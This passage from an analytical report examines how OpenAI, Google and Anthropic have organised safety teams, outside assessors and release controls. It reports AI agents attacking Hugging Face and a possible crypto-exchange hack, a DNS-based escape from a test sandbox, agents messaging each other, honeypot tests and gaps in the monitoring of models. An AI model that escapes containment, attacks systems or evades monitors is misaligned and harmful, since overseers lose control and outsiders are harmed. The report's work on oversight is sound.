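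The subject had already caused OpenAI trouble on 1 September, when The Information published an article about a technique behind the company's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a shared memo meant for the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

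OpenAI also faced political pressure over outside review. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company on 9 September that recent reporting suggested it might have limited an independent audit by METR and Redwood Research. Three days later Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR. This had not happened by November, when OpenAI included METR among four organisations it would let assess its work from inside the company.

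Their other fear was that colleagues would stop speaking openly. They asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. Most of the evidence that people had become afraid comes from the three themselves, who no longer worked there. But their practical point holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because a researcher who knows only that three colleagues broke unspecified rules will find it safest to send METR as little as possible.

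### Reporting lines before and after

AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* reports that Glaese answers to Chen. Chen announced her new post, which fits that account. OpenAI is not known to have named the executive above Heidecke, so the table starts with each team's leader.

| Staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model Behavior | Joanne Jang | August 2025: Max Schwarzer, head of post-training |
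| Model policy | Andrea Vallone → Johannes Heidecke | End of 2025: Heidecke, as a temporary arrangement |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | By February 2026: the managers of several other teams |
| Safety teams | Johannes Heidecke | July 2026: Saachi Jain → Mia Glaese → Mark Chen |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | By August 2026: subject leaders → Jain → Glaese → Chen |
| Alignment | Mia Glaese | July 2026: Glaese → Chen, with the safety teams now also under her |

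By August, OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety rather than its interim head. Most of these posts had changed hands since 2024. Obsolete names five technical leaders who joined the board's first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of them, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight, still held the same or similar jobs.

A tester who thinks a launch should wait now takes the objection to Jain, then Glaese, then Chen. Glaese and Chen are also responsible for the progress of research. Outside that reporting line, the Safety Advisory Group can still recommend against a release, and the board's committee can still delay one. The three dismissed researchers sent their letter to both bodies and to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, but did not address it to the executives who managed safety and research.

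## Whether merging or separating teams has served work on catastrophic risk

Executives have defended reorganizations by what they hoped to gain, and departing staff have criticised them by what they expected to lose. Results are a better guide than either. Six questions cover most of what can change when a company moves the people who work on catastrophic risk:

1. Did they receive the staff and computing power they needed, or that the company had promised?
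2. Did they see new models early enough to change them?
3. Could they delay a release or stop a dangerous experiment?
4. Did they find serious faults before an accident or an outsider did?
5. Did experienced people stay?
6. Could they report bad news to the board, outside reviewers or the public without risking their jobs?

The fourth question matters most, because money, access and authority are useful only if they help someone find a fault or get it fixed. The table applies all six questions to five reorganizations. Microsoft's closure of Trustworthy Computing as a separate group concerned ordinary computer security, but it is a useful comparison because the company kept a release gate.

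| | Microsoft closes Trustworthy Computing, 2014 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, 2024 | Google moves responsible AI staff into DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI puts safety teams under research, 2026 | Google moves responsibility staff out of DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | Some job cuts; budget unknown | Less computing power than promised; later amount unknown | Unknown | More computing power for monitoring; team budgets unknown | Computing access reportedly kept; budget unknown |
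| **Early access** | Kept | Unknown | Intended; result unknown | Intended; result unknown | Staff feared losing it; result unknown |
| **Power to delay** | Kept | The team had none | None announced | Staff on call can pause risky activity; no new power over launches announced | None announced |
| **Faults found** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some found, some missed; no earlier figures to compare | Unknown |
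| **Staff kept** | Undisclosed number laid off | Both leaders and several researchers left | Unknown | Several senior people left; OpenAI dismissed three others | Google refused requests to stay; later departures unknown |
| **Freedom to report** | Unknown | Exit agreements discouraged criticism | Unknown | Disputed | Staff objected internally; effect of the move unknown |

The row on faults is almost empty, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether any of the changes made dangerous faults easier to find. The clearest bad result is the loss of staff after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including John Schulman, who left after the team's two leaders did. Schulman had taken over the alignment work. Microsoft has the best results on access and authority, but it was enforcing mature rules about known kinds of software flaws.

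### The case for integration

Safety staff who work beside developers can learn of a change while there is still time to object. Mark Chen used this argument in his memo on the July 2026 merger at OpenAI. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users gives the argument some support, since the problem began with a change to a reward during training.

Integration may also help safety staff get computing power. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended monitoring to much more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning.

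OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team. A separate safety team could have designed the same system, but it would have had to persuade research managers to give up the computing power. An executive in charge of both research and safety can require them to do so.

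OpenAI also turned the attack into a test for later models. Staff took the hardest tasks from the cyberattack evaluation and added honeypots, which gave the model a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra, the company's next major model, never tried, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This is encouraging, though a model that recognised the honeypots would also have left those systems alone.

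Research leaders don't always favour speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable and AI did more of the research (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

Supporters of independent teams can reply that teams don't need a common manager to share a procedure. OpenAI's most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research staff together, and still could if each group had its own executive. Anthropic's 2025 protections for Claude Opus 4 also depended on several teams responding to the same test results.

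A shared manager can also settle a serious dispute privately, and may be responsible for the project that the testers want to delay. The OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over a different issue, advertising in ChatGPT, but described a similar problem. She wrote that the company's business created "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

### The Columbia accident and the case for independence

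The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented example of the danger of making safety staff depend on the people they check. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In the first volume of its report (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

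NASA had safety staff at the relevant meetings, but the board found that they were passive and gave worried engineers no way to raise concerns. The shuttle programme paid for the safety organisation that was supposed to check it, and that organisation could not do detailed analyses independently. The board thought cost and schedule pressure could therefore affect safety decisions without anyone intending it.

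Managers had also reversed the burden of proof by making the engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of asking for evidence that it was safe. Some responsible AI workers faced a similar demand when product managers asked them to prove that a harmful feature would cost the company money.

NASA had received similar advice after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters that looked independent on an organisation chart, but it mostly set policy and gave advice, while the staff who did the daily safety work still depended on the programmes.

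The Columbia board recommended a separate technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would also take direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

An AI company that followed this advice would give a separate budget to the person who decides whether a model can launch without passing a required test, and would not judge that person's performance by launches. None of the five reorganizations in the table created such a post. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest, but it relies largely on the staff it oversees for information.

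The board recommended separating some work but combining other work. It criticised the shuttle programme's integration office for not covering the orbiter, which carried the crew. Foam from the tank had damaged one of the orbiter's wings, so the danger involved parts handled by different specialists. The board wanted one office able to examine the whole vehicle. An AI company has a similar need when a reward designed by researchers encourages an agent to look for a hole in a network designed by security engineers.

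NASA's remedy would also be harder to apply to AI, because an independent authority can refuse a waiver only if there is a written standard worth enforcing. The shuttle had flown for more than 20 years with the same basic design and a large body of written requirements. AI developers may change a model many times in a month, and they have no agreed requirement for alignment.

### Three lines of defence

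Banks and other companies often try to get both closeness and independence by giving the two jobs to different people. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett adapted their model for AI companies:

1. Researchers and product teams manage the risks of their own work.
2. Risk specialists help them, set common standards and challenge their decisions.
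3. Internal auditors check how well everyone else manages risk, and report to the board.

Suppose a company bars models under test from reaching the internet. The researchers would set up the isolation, and safety and security specialists would decide what counts as isolated. An auditor might then pick 50 of the last 1,000 experiments at random and find that four gave the model a way to reach the internet, which would suggest that about 80 of the 1,000 did. The auditor would give this estimate to the board, so no research manager could keep it private.

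Schuett's model helps distinguish safer mergers from riskier ones. Alignment researchers who train a model to behave well are doing first-line work and have good reason to work alongside its developers. People who judge whether the finished model is safe enough belong in the second line, where sharing a manager with first-line staff is more of a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI placed both kinds of staff under Mia Glaese. Google moved responsibility staff to global affairs, which separated testers from developers, in line with Schuett's model, but put the testers in a division with its own interest in reassuring results.

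Schuett expected that making three groups responsible for risk would reveal risks that no team was covering and help the board oversee management. Experience in banking is less encouraging, since many banks had versions of this arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Each group can assume that another will catch a problem. Auditors also tend to check whether people follow the rules, which is of limited use when nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for a deceptive model.

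### David Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thought the problem was more fundamental than the rules. He left after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models.

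Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as AI systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. He thought the recent mistakes were typical of how quickly and flexibly they worked, not the fault of careless individuals.

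He wanted AI laboratories to work more like the aviation and nuclear industries, with several layers of protection, so that one person's error could not lead to a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

If Robinson is right, arguments about reporting lines overlook a lot. In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw a real warning that agents were exchanging messages and let the test continue. Having those staff report to a different vice president might have changed nothing if everyone involved saw occasional failures as normal.

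But reporting lines and budgets also shape a culture, because employees notice whose objections succeed. The Columbia board also blamed NASA's culture, and the changes it recommended were largely about money and authority. Robinson's account best supports the narrower point that a company can have a detailed frontier safety policy and still work too fast to follow the policy's intent.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power has limits. Reactor operators and airlines learned many of their precautions from accidents, and their engineers usually understood how the machines could fail. Robinson wrote that the AI industry had not managed to define alignment. AI companies can still copy precautions that don't require understanding a model, such as putting several separate barriers between a test and the internet.

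### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had paused some training. News coverage connected the decision with a rating of Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but OpenAI described two causes:

- **Late July.** After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- **7 August.** Internal tests left open whether Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI slowed its development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
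- **18 August.** OpenAI announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
- **28 August.** The large run restarted under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September.** OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The rating therefore contributed to the delays, but the two-week pause had begun before it. OpenAI's frontier safety policy had some effect, since it required the company to slow Astra's development and not just its release.

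These delays came within weeks of the merger that put safety under research. Critics who expected that such an arrangement would never delay research were wrong in this case. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

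The pause was a weak test of safety staff's authority, though, because OpenAI's models had just attacked another company and executives had strong reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI has not disclosed who proposed the pause, who opposed it, or whether anyone had asked for one before the attack. A delay prompted by a private warning, without public embarrassment, would be stronger evidence of that authority.

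The improvements did not hold for long. On 20 September an agent working on a search task got out of its test environment by sending questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver it had access to, a service that converts website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said it would not resume until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system further to look for other faults.

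OpenAI published a report on this escape within a week. It had taken much longer to connect its agents' behaviour in May with a danger to outsiders. OpenAI had improved its response to such incidents more than its prevention of them. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

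### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). METR had been checking Anthropic's arguments about this risk for a year.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of catastrophic harm from sabotage by Anthropic's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by two of its own researchers and another by METR. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. The public could therefore compare an internal opinion with an outside one, which few company reorganizations have made possible.

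Outside review also became part of how companies revised their reports. METR first reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a new version on 3 March, and METR (2026) wrote a second review to cover the changes. METR followed a similar procedure for the section on automated research in a later report, and kept both its original and updated reviews available. Outsiders can therefore read these reviews as well as the company's final wording.

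By July 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. METR examined that estimate in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models still had limited capabilities, and less because the safeguards or alignment training worked well.

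METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the models' limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as Anthropic builds more capable models, whether or not the company changes its safety teams.

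Anthropic had disclosed several of its own mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, and another in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Publishing such mistakes is good evidence that employees could report them, but it does not show that the safeguards were adequate.

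METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI then formalised a third arrangement, in which assessors work inside a company but belong to another organisation. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

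| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Company's control over publication** | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

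This arrangement addresses the main weakness on each side of the argument. An assessor inside the company can learn about a new model early and question the people who built it. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't decide the assessor's salary or promotion, and a manager can't end a disagreement by reassigning the person who raised it.

But the assessors have no announced power to delay a release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises, but examiners represent a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can criticise Anthropic and publish its reasons, but it has to rely on executives, the board or public opinion to bring about change. Its access also depends on an agreement with the company. Around the time of Robinson's essay, AI executives promised the White House that they would bring in outside analysts as an alternative to government rules.

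Redactions matter less if assessors can tell readers whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. In its October review of Anthropic, METR warned that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, so readers could allow for that without seeing them.

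Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, could discourage others from doing so, even if the company had good grounds. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, commented on the three dismissals in remarks quoted by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026). He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify a step as damaging as dismissal. An embedded assessor could report whether employees had become less willing to talk, if OpenAI treated the subject as within the agreed scope.

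### Staff fears in November 2026

By late November, concern had spread beyond the people who had resigned. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown the internal models were hard to contain or control.

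Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

A release gate does not protect against a model that a company never releases, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Such a model may still write code, run experiments and help train its successor, so safety staff also need the power to stop internal use. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts is a partial example.

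The Axios report relies on unnamed people and can't show how many employees share their view. Still, it describes similar fears at companies that organise their safety staff differently. So does Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and resigned that September. *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?* (Philbrick, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon is one person, and he trained models, but few others have publicly compared the two companies from the inside.

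### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparisons between companies offer little evidence on whether merging or separating teams helps, because few companies build the most advanced models and each has reorganized its safety staff only a handful of times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported unauthorized actions by their agents in the summer of 2026, despite their different structures. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the behavior at Anthropic and Meta as similar to OpenAI's. But ABC News reported that only OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test, while in the other cases the companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

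The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions during cyberattack tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking the companies by these figures would require knowing how many tests each model took and how hard they were. Even then, the ranking would be better evidence about the models than about how the teams that trained them were managed.

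OpenAI also changed too many things at once for the merger's effect to be easily isolated. Between July and September 2026 it merged the safety teams, lost senior staff, stopped having a single head of preparedness, rebuilt its test environments, expanded monitoring and trained a much more capable model. If its agents cause fewer incidents in 2027, any of the technical changes could be responsible. If they cause more, the new model's abilities could have outweighed a real improvement in how the teams work.

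Companies often reorganize because something has already gone wrong, which makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. A team losing an argument over resources may lose staff before the company dissolves or merges it. Superalignment had struggled to get computing power for months before OpenAI dissolved it, so the closure was at least partly a result of the team's already weak position.

Even a count of faults found can mislead. Suppose a company's models contain 20 serious faults before a merger and its staff find 10 of them. After the merger, more capable models contain 60 and the staff find 15. The number found has risen by half, but the share found has fallen from 50% to 25%. Outsiders would see only the 10 and the 15, and only if the company published them.

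Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A full description of a monitoring gap could help someone exploit it, and a list of rejected launches could reveal unreleased products. But companies could publish how many days testers had the model before each launch, or how often executives overruled a recommendation to wait, without revealing monitoring gaps or unreleased products. Embedded assessors may eventually supply such figures, but most arrived after the reorganizations and will have to reconstruct the earlier period from company records and the memories of people, many of whom have left.
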